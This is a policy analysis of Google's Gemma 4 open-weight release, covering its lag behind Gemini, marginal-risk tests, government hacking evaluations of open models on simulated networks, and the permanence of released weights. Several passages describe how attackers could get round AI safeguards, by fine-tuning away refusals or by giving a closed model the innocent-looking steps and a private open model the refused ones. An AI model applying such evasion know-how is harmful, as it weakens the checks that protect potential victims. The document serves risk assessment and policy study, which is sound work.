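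Gemma 4 still performs like a Gemini model from March 2025. It was twelve months behind Google's frontier on the day it came out, and is now more than nineteen months behind, measured to Carbon's general release. The gap normally widens whenever Google improves Gemini, then shrinks abruptly when a new Gemma arrives. Release day is the right time to apply the trailing test, because that is when Gemma is closest to Gemini and when Google makes a choice it can't reverse.

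### Why votes make the models look closer

On Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Gemma 4 looks much closer to the frontier. In the June 2026 table in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the largest Gemma 4 stood at 1451, and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 1508. The difference is −57 points from Gemma's side, so

expected win rate of Gemma 4 = 1 / (1 + 10^(57/400)) = 1 / (1 + 1.39) = 0.42

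Claude Fable 5 ranked first, 57 points ahead of Gemma, so voters should prefer Gemma's answer to Claude's about 42% of the time. The two ratings have margins of error of 8 and 9 points, which could move that figure to between about 40% and 44%. No Gemini model appears in that table, but since Claude ranked first, Google's best model can't have been more than 57 points ahead of Gemma.

Near-even splits like this have occurred before. In the table in *Gemma 2*, the largest Gemma model trailed the leader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 68 points, which gives an expected win rate of 40%. Gemma 3 trailed xAI's Grok 3 by 74 points in March 2025, which also gives 40%. The best Gemini model led Gemma by 48 points in the *Gemma 2* table and by 46 in the March 2025 table, so Arena suggests that Gemma has roughly kept pace with Gemini rather than catching up.

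Arena makes the gap between Gemma and Gemini look small because most visitors ask for things that both models can handle. If someone wants a recipe or a polite email, the better model's answer will be little better, and the vote comes down to tone and layout. Arena also understates the gap between two versions of Gemma 4. The 26-billion-parameter version, which runs faster because it uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for each word, was 13 points below the largest version on Arena. That means voters should prefer the smaller one 48% of the time, even though the two are far apart on harder tests.

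| Test | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Gemma 4, 26 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | 1451 | 1438 |
| Hard tasks at the command line (Terminal Bench Hard) | 36% | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5% | 8.7% |
| Finding passages in long texts (MRCR v2) | 66% | 44% |
| Customer service for a phone company (Tau2 telecom) | 69% | 43% |

Voters could barely tell these models apart, and their scores differed by only 13 points, but one completed two and a half times as many command-line tasks as the other. A 57-point difference could therefore come with a much larger gap in performance on such tasks.

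Small differences in reliability matter in long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 97%. An Arena voter comparing single steps would call them equal. But if the job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, the first model finishes 61% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times) and the second only 22%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. But the misuse that worries people most, such as breaking into a well-defended network, also takes many steps, so an Arena rating is a poor guide to how far Gemma trails Gemini in those tasks.

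### How a small model catches up

#### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a larger teacher's probabilities for the next word. The Gemma 2 team gives the quantity to be minimised, called the loss, as

loss = − Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

Here c is the text so far, x is a possible next word, P_T(x | c) is the probability the teacher gives x, and P_S(x | c) is the probability the small model, or student, gives x. The sum runs over every word in the vocabulary.

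For the sentence "She poured the tea into the …", the teacher might give "cup" 70%, "mug" 20% and "pot" 10%. A student with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.80. An overconfident student that gives "cup" 90% and the others 5% each has a loss of 0.97, so training pushes it back towards the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary training on a text where the next word was "cup" would do the opposite, because the loss depends only on the probability of "cup". It would be 0.36 for the first student and 0.11 for the overconfident one. The student would need many similar sentences to learn that people also pour tea into mugs and pots. The teacher has already been trained on such sentences, so its probabilities give the student this information in a single example.

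To test how much this helps, the Gemma 2 team trained two 2-billion-parameter models on 500 billion word fragments each, one in the ordinary way and one by distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the ordinary one averaged 60.3. The team also compared smaller models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A distilled model with 400 million parameters reached 17, the same as an ordinary model with 1 billion, two and a half times as many.

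A better teacher helps too, if training is long enough. When the Gemma 3 team trained the same student with a small teacher and with a large one, the small teacher gave better results in short runs, but the large one gave better results in long runs. Google trains Gemma for a long time, so improvements in its large models should carry over to Gemma. The team also made the process more efficient by sampling 256 vocabulary entries at each position instead of storing the teacher's probabilities for all 262,000.

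Distillation can't fully explain why the distance shrinks. Google trained the largest Gemma 2 model without it, and that model still caught up with Gemini 1.0 Pro in about half a year. Google wrote only that Gemma 4's initial training was similar to Gemma 3's, so it probably used distillation again.

#### Reasoning before answering

Early Gemini and Gemma models answered straight away. A "thinking" model first writes out a chain of reasoning, often a long one, in which it can try an approach, spot a mistake and start again. Google trains models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The Gemini Team found that the model became more accurate in maths, programming and science as it was allowed to think more.

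Google launched its first experimental thinking model, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, in December 2024, and added a thinking mode to Gemma sixteen months later. Gemma's scores then jumped much as Gemini's had. Gemini's score on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 18% with 1.5 Pro to 88% with 2.5 Pro, while Gemma's score on the 2026 AIME rose from 21% with Gemma 3 to 89% with Gemma 4.

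Thinking helps small models catch up with larger ones by letting them work longer on a problem. A model that can't solve a problem in one go may solve it in many smaller steps, and people who run Gemma on their own computers can let it think for as long as they like. But the Gemma 4 team reported its maths and science scores only with thinking switched on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from thinking.

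#### Training and design

Some of the progress clearly has other causes. Neither Gemma 2 nor Gemma 3 had a thinking mode, and the largest model in each family had 27 billion parameters, yet the MATH score rose from 56% to 89% and the HiddenMath score from 15% to 60%. The Gemma 3 team mostly credited a new recipe for the final stage of training, which rewarded the model for correct maths answers and for code that ran properly. Gemma 3's largest model was also trained by distillation, unlike Gemma 2's, which may have contributed.

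The amount of training text also grew, from 6 trillion word fragments for the largest first-generation model to 13 trillion for the largest Gemma 2 and 14 trillion for the largest Gemma 3. The Gemma 2 team argued that small models were still "under-trained", and it trained its distilled models on more than 50 times the amount of text recommended for their size under the standard theory. The extra training is expensive for Google, but it doesn't make the model more expensive for users to run, because the finished model is no larger.

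Design changes mostly helped with long texts. To write each new word, a model uses a record of the earlier ones, which it keeps in the computer's memory. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers use only the last 1,024 word fragments, which makes the record much smaller. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model with a long input, a similar arrangement cut the memory needed for the record from 60% of the model's size to less than 15%. Gemma 2 could process about 8,000 word fragments at once, and Gemma 3 can process 128,000.

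Gemma 3 could take in long texts but was poor at using them. It scored 33% on GraphWalks, which requires a model to follow connections through a large network described in the text, while the largest Gemma 4 scored 82%. Neither model used thinking on this test, so the improvement must have come from training and design.

### Why limiting size does not limit ability

Keeping Gemma small won't keep it safely behind Gemini for long, because small models improve quickly. The smallest Gemma 4 model, released thirteen months after Gemma 3, "roughly matches Gemma 3 27B performance with 10x less parameters", according to the team.

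| Benchmark | Smallest Gemma 4, 2.3 billion | Largest Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The small model is better than Gemma 3 at maths and programming, where thinking helps most, but worse on tests of general knowledge. Both do poorly on command-line tasks. The team's claim is fair overall, though "10x" slightly overstates the difference in size. The 2.3 billion figure excludes a large lookup table that the model also needs. With the table included, the model has about 5 billion parameters, which is still less than a fifth of Gemma 3's size.

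If a government had banned the release of models with more than 27 billion parameters in March 2025, to prevent open models from surpassing Gemma 3, Google could still have legally released the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 a year later. Gemma 4 scores 82% on GPQA Diamond, nearly twice Gemma 3's score. To keep open models at Gemma 3's level, the government would have had to lower the limit to about 5 billion parameters within thirteen months, and then keep lowering it.

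It would also have had to decide whether to count all of a model's parameters or only those in use at one time. The 26-billion-parameter model is a "mixture of experts", so its network is divided into many parts and only a few of them work on any given word. It is nearly as big as Gemma 3 in total but only about a seventh as big if you count the parameters in use at one time.

Model size still affects ability at any given time. Within Gemma 4, the score on Humanity's Last Exam falls from 19.5% for the largest model to 5.2% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Keeping Gemma small therefore keeps it behind a Gemini model built with the same methods, but doesn't keep it below any fixed level of ability.

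### When Gemini is late

The lag is the time between two release dates, and Google can change either of them. If the first Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out six months later and nothing else had changed, Gemma 4's lag on GPQA Diamond would have been six months instead of twelve, but Gemma 4 would have been just as capable and dangerous.

Google had such a delay in 2026. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June. Google missed that target and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in early August. Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the delay on the company's failure to prioritize programming. Google released three smaller Flash models in the meantime. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the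 best of them was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at programming and at tasks that models carry out on their own.

During those months, Gemma 4 was closer to Google's frontier than Google had planned. How a late Gemini affects Gemma releases depends on the release rule. If Gemma must stay a certain number of points behind the best Gemini, the delay restricts Gemma immediately, because a strong new Gemma might come too close to the model Google is still selling. If Gemma may match any Gemini that is at least a year old, the effect comes a year later. For example, if a Gemini model slips from June to October 2026, an equally capable Gemma could be released in October 2027 instead of June 2027. A delay could also hold Gemma back directly, since Google may have a weaker teacher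 model to train it with.

Delays also change how far Gemma trails other companies' models. In August 2026, Albergotti judged in *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown* that Google's best models were six months behind the state of the art in programming. A Gemma model that trailed Gemini by a year would then have been about eighteen months behind the best programming models. Less than three months later, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index, so by that measure the same Gemma model would have been only a year behind the frontier.

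Google's pace had picked up sharply by then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a document for Gemini 3.8 Flash that Google updated on 2 September, and both Gemini 4 models were on general release ten weeks later. A new Gemma that was too close to Gemini in August might have been well behind it by November, even if Google had not changed it. It would then have passed the trailing test, although a criminal could still do just as much with its weights.

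## Whether comparable models already exist

How well Google's availability test works depends partly on the hardware available to someone who might misuse Gemma. When the largest Gemma 4 model came out in April 2026, anyone with a powerful server could already download and run a model that people liked about as much, but someone with only one gaming graphics card probably couldn't. The most important comparison for safety is between Gemma's dangerous abilities and those of other downloadable models, and Google hasn't published it. Even if applying the test to a single release leads to a sensible decision, the total risk can still rise over many releases.

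### Working out the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating how much risk an open model adds for a single threat. The list below applies them to a criminal with modest skills who uses the largest Gemma 4 model to try to break into a small company's network.

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. This criminal works alone, owns a gaming computer and has no inside help.
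2. Work out how much of this happens anyway. Criminals already have Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and breaking into systems, and "fuzzers", which feed a program malformed input until it crashes. They also have other AI models.
3. List the existing defences. Companies install updates, layer their security so that one hole isn't enough, and pay rewards to people who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds something. Google published no hacking scores for Gemma 4. The nearest clue is its 36% on hard command-line tasks, which doesn't show how much it would help a criminal.
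5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can run Gemma on their own code, and they have better access to their own systems than an intruder does. A small company may have nobody to do this.
6. State the assumptions. One is that fine-tuning wouldn't make Gemma much better at hacking. Another is that companies install updates promptly.

Without hacking scores for Gemma and its rivals, nobody outside Google can finish the exercise.

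The answer also depends on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular victim and run it on a laptop. Google's 2024 assessment of a "negligible" effect covered every threat at once, so readers can't tell which ones the Gemma team had considered. Critics of open models were often no more careful. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked left out at least part of the analysis.

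NTIA (2024), the US agency that Google had advised on open models, published its own report that July and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Models with downloadable weights pose more of the risk than closed models do.
- Large AI models pose more of it than small AI models or other technology, such as search engines.
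- Future open models would add to the risk from weights that people can already download.

NTIA gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of small ones. By that standard, the first Gemma, with 7 billion, was part of the baseline for comparison. The smallest Gemma 4 is too, even though it roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The largest Gemma 4 is big enough to fall outside that baseline, and it meets the condition about closed models because Google can't watch or suspend its users. Whether it meets the condition about existing weights depends on what other models people could download.

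The agency also warned that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It pointed out that researchers mostly study models after their release, so they may not find evidence that a model adds risk until it is too late to recall the model.

### Why closed services are a weak comparison

The first Gemma report compared Gemma with the "larger systems" that people could already use, without separating closed services from downloadable models. The distinction matters little for harmless uses, since a student who wants help with chemistry will do at least as well with Gemini. But if a fraudster wants 10,000 personalised scam emails, Gemini may refuse or Google may suspend the account, while nobody monitors a private copy of Gemma. If Gemini were the only alternative, Gemma would add a lot to the fraudster's options, even though Gemini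 writes better emails.

How much it would add depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since people can often get around their safeguards too. But the safeguards do make a difference in hacking. When British and American officials tested leading US models in July 2026, they asked for the system-level safeguards to be disabled so that they could find out the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get the version with safeguards, so they are least likely to have full use of the abilities that make a closed model dangerous. Google therefore can't count those abilities as available in the way that Gemini's help with chemistry is.

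Google could have avoided the problem in 2024 by citing models that were already available to download. Mistral AI had released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Meta's Llama 2 had been available since July 2023 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

### What else people could download

The table lists leading open-weight alternatives at three Gemma launches. The Arena ratings for Gemma 3 come from the Gemma team's table of March 2025. The Gemma 4 ratings, from *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, date from 19 June 2026, eleven weeks after launch.

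| Gemma model | Open alternatives already out | How they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7 billion (February 2024) | Mistral 7B; Mixtral 8x7B; Llama 2, up to 70 billion | Mistral 7B averaged 61.0 on six benchmarks, Gemma 63.8; the other two were much larger |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion (March 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion each | Arena: R1 1363, Gemma 1338, V3 1318 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion (April 2026) | GLM 5, 744 billion; Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Arena: GLM 1457, Gemma 1451, Kimi 1450 |

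Google's case was strongest for the first Gemma. Mistral 7B was the same size and nearly as good, so even people with an ordinary computer gained little from Gemma. On six benchmarks run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Gemma's lead came mostly from one test of school mathematics.

By March 2025, the argument that comparable models already existed was weaker, because DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was the only open model ranked above Gemma 3 in the Gemma team's Arena table. That may be why the Gemma 3 report referred to larger "powerful" models and no longer to "more powerful" ones.

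In June 2026 the largest Gemma 4 ranked 43rd on Arena overall. Seven entries for open models ranked higher, and those models had between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their lead was small. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 24 points ahead, so voters should prefer its answers to Gemma 4's about 53% of the time. Some of those models, such as GLM 5.2 in June, came out after Gemma 4, so Google couldn't have relied on them when it released Gemma 4 in April. GLM 5 was already out, but its lead of six points is within the margins of error. So when Gemma 4 launched, at least one open model matched it, though perhaps none was clearly better.

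### One graphics card or a server

GLM 5 ties with the largest Gemma 4 on Arena, but it can't replace Gemma for people who lack the hardware to run it. In compressed form, the largest Gemma 4 takes up 19.2 gigabytes, plus about 1.1 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,000 word fragments, so it fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. GLM 5, compressed to the same degree, would take about 460 gigabytes, or the memory of 20 such cards. It uses only 40 billion of its parameters for any one word, but the computer has to keep all 744 billion in memory because the next word may use different ones.

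The smallest open model from another company in the June table, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and would still need about 175 gigabytes of memory. It scored 15 points below Gemma 4. Before Gemma 4, the best model in the table that could run on a single card was Gemma 3, which scored 85 points lower. The table leaves out other small open models, so the actual improvement was probably smaller. Even so, Gemma 4 was better than any model people with one card had been able to run, and Google advertised it that way.

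People without a server can rent one or use a company that hosts open models, both at low cost. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

More importantly, renting involves another company, which knows which models it runs and usually who is paying. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that developers could work with hosting companies to moderate use. NTIA noted that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. These controls don't apply when someone runs a model on a gaming computer at home.

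In April 2026, open rivals had the same general ability as Gemma 4 but not the same conditions of access. The difference hardly matters to a criminal gang or an intelligence service with its own servers, and Gemma added little for them. It matters more to individuals with few resources, who are among the people Google had in mind when it defined its critical level for weapons.

### What the hacking tests found

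The AISI study is more useful for safety than Arena ratings because it measured an ability that could do harm. AISI used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, exploiting websites and breaking codes. AISI graded the tasks by how much experience a person would normally need to complete them. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner, and eight required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

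AISI also built simulated computer networks, or "cyber ranges", in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten tries.

| Open model | Closed model at a similar level, narrow tasks | Closed model at a similar level, The Last Ones |
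|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The estimate for whole attacks is less reliable because it comes from only a few networks, none of which had active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than it found.

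These results mostly help Google's case. Gemma 4 was about a year behind Gemini in science when it came out. If it was also a year behind in hacking, a criminal with a server could already download a better model, since even the open models of 2025 trailed by less than a year. But that is a big assumption, and AISI reported no results for Gemma.

A test of another open model later the same month shows why. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On general benchmarks it did almost as well as the best closed models. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, wrote that it typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though he suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.)

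Kimi K3 was far behind frontier US models at hacking. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and measures how far it gets towards a working attack (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They also ran a test called The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

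| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The results rest on a small set of tests, and the two institutes called them preliminary, but a separate evaluation is consistent with them. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the challenges in the hardest set.

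Kimi K3 still finished the entire Last Ones attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Two years later, an open model could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself in a simulation. Kapoor and colleagues' finding of low added risk was reasonable at the time, but Google couldn't safely reuse it for a model released in 2026.

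The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 scores lower on hacking than on general tests because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, which a White House adviser had accused the company of doing. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. If this explanation is right, it weakens the argument that Gemma is no more dangerous than its rivals. Google trains Gemma on its own larger models and doesn't have to go through the safeguards that outsiders face, so Gemma could pick up abilities that a rival with the same general scores lacks. Google may filter such material out, and it would take hacking tests on both models to find out whether Gemma is more capable.

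OpenAI has made this kind of comparison for biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. A developer should apply the availability test as OpenAI did, by naming rival models that people can download and comparing them on a dangerous ability.

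The result also shows the limits of the availability test. The best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had proposed a wide safety margin for open models, for example by setting the limit halfway to expert level. All of these models would probably have been too capable to release under a limit like that, yet each was acceptable under the availability test because the others already existed.

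### How small steps add up

Every model that passes the availability test adds to what is already available. The next developer can point to it and release something slightly more capable, and the one after that can do the same. The total risk can therefore grow substantially even if every release passes the test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals commit 1,000 serious break-ins a year before anyone releases an open model, and that most people would accept up to 200 more in exchange for the benefits of open models. Regulators adopt a version of the availability test that allows any release that adds no more than 20 break-ins to the current level, and each new model adds 18.

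| Release | Break-ins before | Break-ins after | Added by this release (limit 20) | Added since the start (limit 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1,018 | 18, passes | 18, passes |
| 6th | 1,090 | 1,108 | 18, passes | 108, passes |
| 11th | 1,180 | 1,198 | 18, passes | 198, passes |
| 12th | 1,198 | 1,216 | 18, passes | 216, fails |

The twelfth release takes society past the limit, but the regulators' test can't detect this because it doesn't measure change from the original starting point. It would pass the fiftieth release too. If six developers each released two models a year, they would reach the limit within twelve months.

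Researchers often call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces it to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline compares each new model with a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already out, so it rises with every release. All three of Google's earlier Gemma reports used a post-AI baseline, since they compared Gemma with the systems that existed at the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring what each release adds.

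Open models have been improving in this way. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones in June 2026, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 a month later. Kimi K3's eight-point lead on ExploitBench might have looked like a modest improvement on the models people could already download. In November, Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, which had been at the closed frontier in June, on three new, better-protected networks. The lag had hardly changed, but the models anyone could download had become much more capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

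In Google's defence, total risk doesn't have to rise, because security can improve too. If better security prevented 18 break-ins a year for each new model, the total in the example would stay at 1,000. Gemma 4 also didn't lead the open models on Arena, so Google wasn't the company raising the level of open models for people with servers, though it may well have been for people with one graphics card.

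Google could reduce the problem by leaving its own models out of the baseline. Otherwise Gemma 4, which it released partly because others had released similar models, would help justify Gemma 5. Leaving them out wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Google could still cite a Chinese model whose developer had cited Gemma.

European transport regulators have a rule that resembles the availability test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. It works for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays level or falls. A new open model is instead added to the old ones, which remain on people's computers.

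### When other companies publish anyway

The obvious reply is that Google can't stop the rise in break-ins by withholding Gemma. In the example, refusing the twelfth release would keep break-ins at 1,198 instead of 1,216, but only if nobody else released a similar model the following week. Google would lose the benefits of releasing Gemma, and the world would be hardly any safer.

This argument is good but limited. It is compatible with the objection about small steps, since twelve releases can together do serious harm even though each contributes little. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Every mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of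 them liable.

Williams and colleagues examined a slightly different decision, in which a company weakens its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind, referred to comparisons of this kind. The researchers found that such reasoning depends on certain conditions, which also apply to open releases.

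A comparable model matters only if people who want to do harm know about it. An obscure model with alarming abilities may attract few criminals, while Gemma has Google's name on it and a billion downloads. This probably isn't much of a problem for Google's argument now, because GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek are famous too.

People also have to be able to switch to the comparable model easily. Moving from Gemma to GLM 5 takes little effort for someone with a server, but someone with a gaming computer would have to rent equipment, which leaves a trail. The reply that comparable models already exist is therefore weaker in the second case.

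The argument also requires that attackers gain no more from having both models than from having one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths. Gemma could be useful even to an attacker with access to a much better closed model. The attacker could ask the closed model for help with the parts of a plan that look innocent, and use a private copy of Gemma for the parts that the closed model refuses.

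The reply also covers only deliberate misuse. Some harm comes from ordinary people taking a model's bad advice, for instance about their health or when they are suicidal, and this harm grows with the number of users. If Gemma brings AI to people who would otherwise not have used it, it can add to this harm even if equally flawed models already exist.

Comparable models are a strong argument for release when their weights are already public, because nobody can take them back. The argument is much weaker when a company only expects a rival to publish soon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a situation in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will. Google and Moonshot, for example, could each release a dangerous model to avoid being second, even though neither would have released one without expecting the other to.

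For the largest Gemma 4, the reply that comparable models already exist is therefore convincing about well-equipped attackers, provided that GLM 5 or another model available in April 2026 was at least as good at what those attackers wanted to do. Google could have checked this before the launch by running its hacking and weapons tests on a few open rivals and publishing the scores side by side. It had published a similar table for Gemma 2, but with two Gemini models as the comparison instead of open rivals.

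## What the safety framework implies for weights that anyone can download

The trailing and availability tests compare Gemma with other models, whereas Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires protection against weight theft for any model that reaches a Critical Capability Level. Since February 2025, Google has still allowed itself to publish the weights of such a model if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The first version of the framework, from May 2024, fits fairly well with a rule against ever publishing them, because nobody can protect weights that are already on the internet. Google's report on Gemma 4 gives no result for any critical level.

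### How a weaker model can be the riskier one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to use an AI model for a serious crime. A strong closed model could help 600 of them, but its refusals, filters and account checks stop 95% of those, leaving 30. A much weaker open model could help only 200, but its developer can't stop any of them, so it helps more than six times as many criminals.

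In general, the open model is the riskier of the two when

a_open > a_closed × (1 − b)

where a is the share of would-be criminals a model is able to help and b is the share of those whom the closed model's safeguards stop. In the example, the open model would be riskier if it could help more than 30 people. If the safeguards stopped only half of the criminals, the closed model would help 300, and the open model would be safer. So the comparison depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work as well as on the difference in ability.

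Once the weights are released, the developer has to rely mostly on what the model can't do to prevent misuse. The main attraction of an absolute criterion for open models is that a model that can't help with a crime at all adds nothing to the risk of that crime, however freely people can use it.

### What Google cannot undo

*Gemma* admitted in February 2024 that the model's developers could neither prevent malicious fine-tuning nor undo the release. A month later Google (2024) told NTIA that open weights "deserve particular care" because their release is permanent. Hassabis called open release "a one-way door" and said that a company can "close the tap off" if someone misuses a proprietary model.

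Google can't recall downloaded copies of Gemma, filter their answers or suspend their users. Farabet and Lacombe report that NASA and two startups even run Gemma on satellites. If Google discovered that Gemma 4 gave dangerous help, it could publish a corrected version, but anyone who wanted that help would keep the old one.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills as well as weaken its refusals. Researchers from Georgia Tech and the Wild Dolphin Project worked with Google on a version of Gemma that predicts sequences of dolphin sounds. Google's tests on release day therefore measure only how a model behaves before others fine-tune it. Google also publishes versions of Gemma that haven't been trained to hold a conversation or refuse harmful requests. The team released them to help safety researchers and developers, but publishing them reduces the protection that refusals can give.

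Google recognised part of this problem in the first version of its framework. It defined a model's capabilities to include any that people could add through "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning, or through software that turns the model into a working agent. It planned to retest its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It could retest Gemma on the same schedule, but it could do little about a bad result except warn people.

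It is also hard to foresee what outsiders will add. In a later version, Google warned that others may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing its risks. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, ends with a list of future work that includes better estimates of what attackers could achieve. Attackers have years to work on an open model, and they may use methods that did not exist when it was released.

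When Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026, Google counted more than 400 million downloads of the Gemma family. By 20 August the total had passed a billion, an average of roughly 4 million a day between the two dates. Google reported more than 100,000 published variants on both dates, so it may not have updated that figure.

These numbers are rough. According to TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*, Google did not explain how it counted or break the total down by model. A Google engineer said the figure leaves out copies built into Android and Chrome. The number of downloads also isn't the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same model many times. But the exact count hardly matters for recall, because even a thousand copies in private hands would be too many to get back.

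The Gemma 4 team wrote that it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". In practice, it can only read reports of misuse and look at variants that people publish.

Permanence also has advantages. India's National Health Authority uses Gemma 4 to turn medical reports into standard digital formats, in an app with more than 100 million Android downloads. The authority can keep using the same model for as long as it likes, whereas customers using Gemini 2.0 Flash had to switch models when Google shut it down.

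### Guarding the weights and limiting their use

Google has divided its safeguards into two kinds since the first version of the framework. Deployment mitigations limit what people can get out of a model Google offers. Security mitigations protect the weights, mainly against theft. Google needs both because, as Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) notes, anyone with the weights can remove most of the limits on use. A thief who stole Gemini would have the same freedom as someone who downloads Gemma, but with a more capable model.

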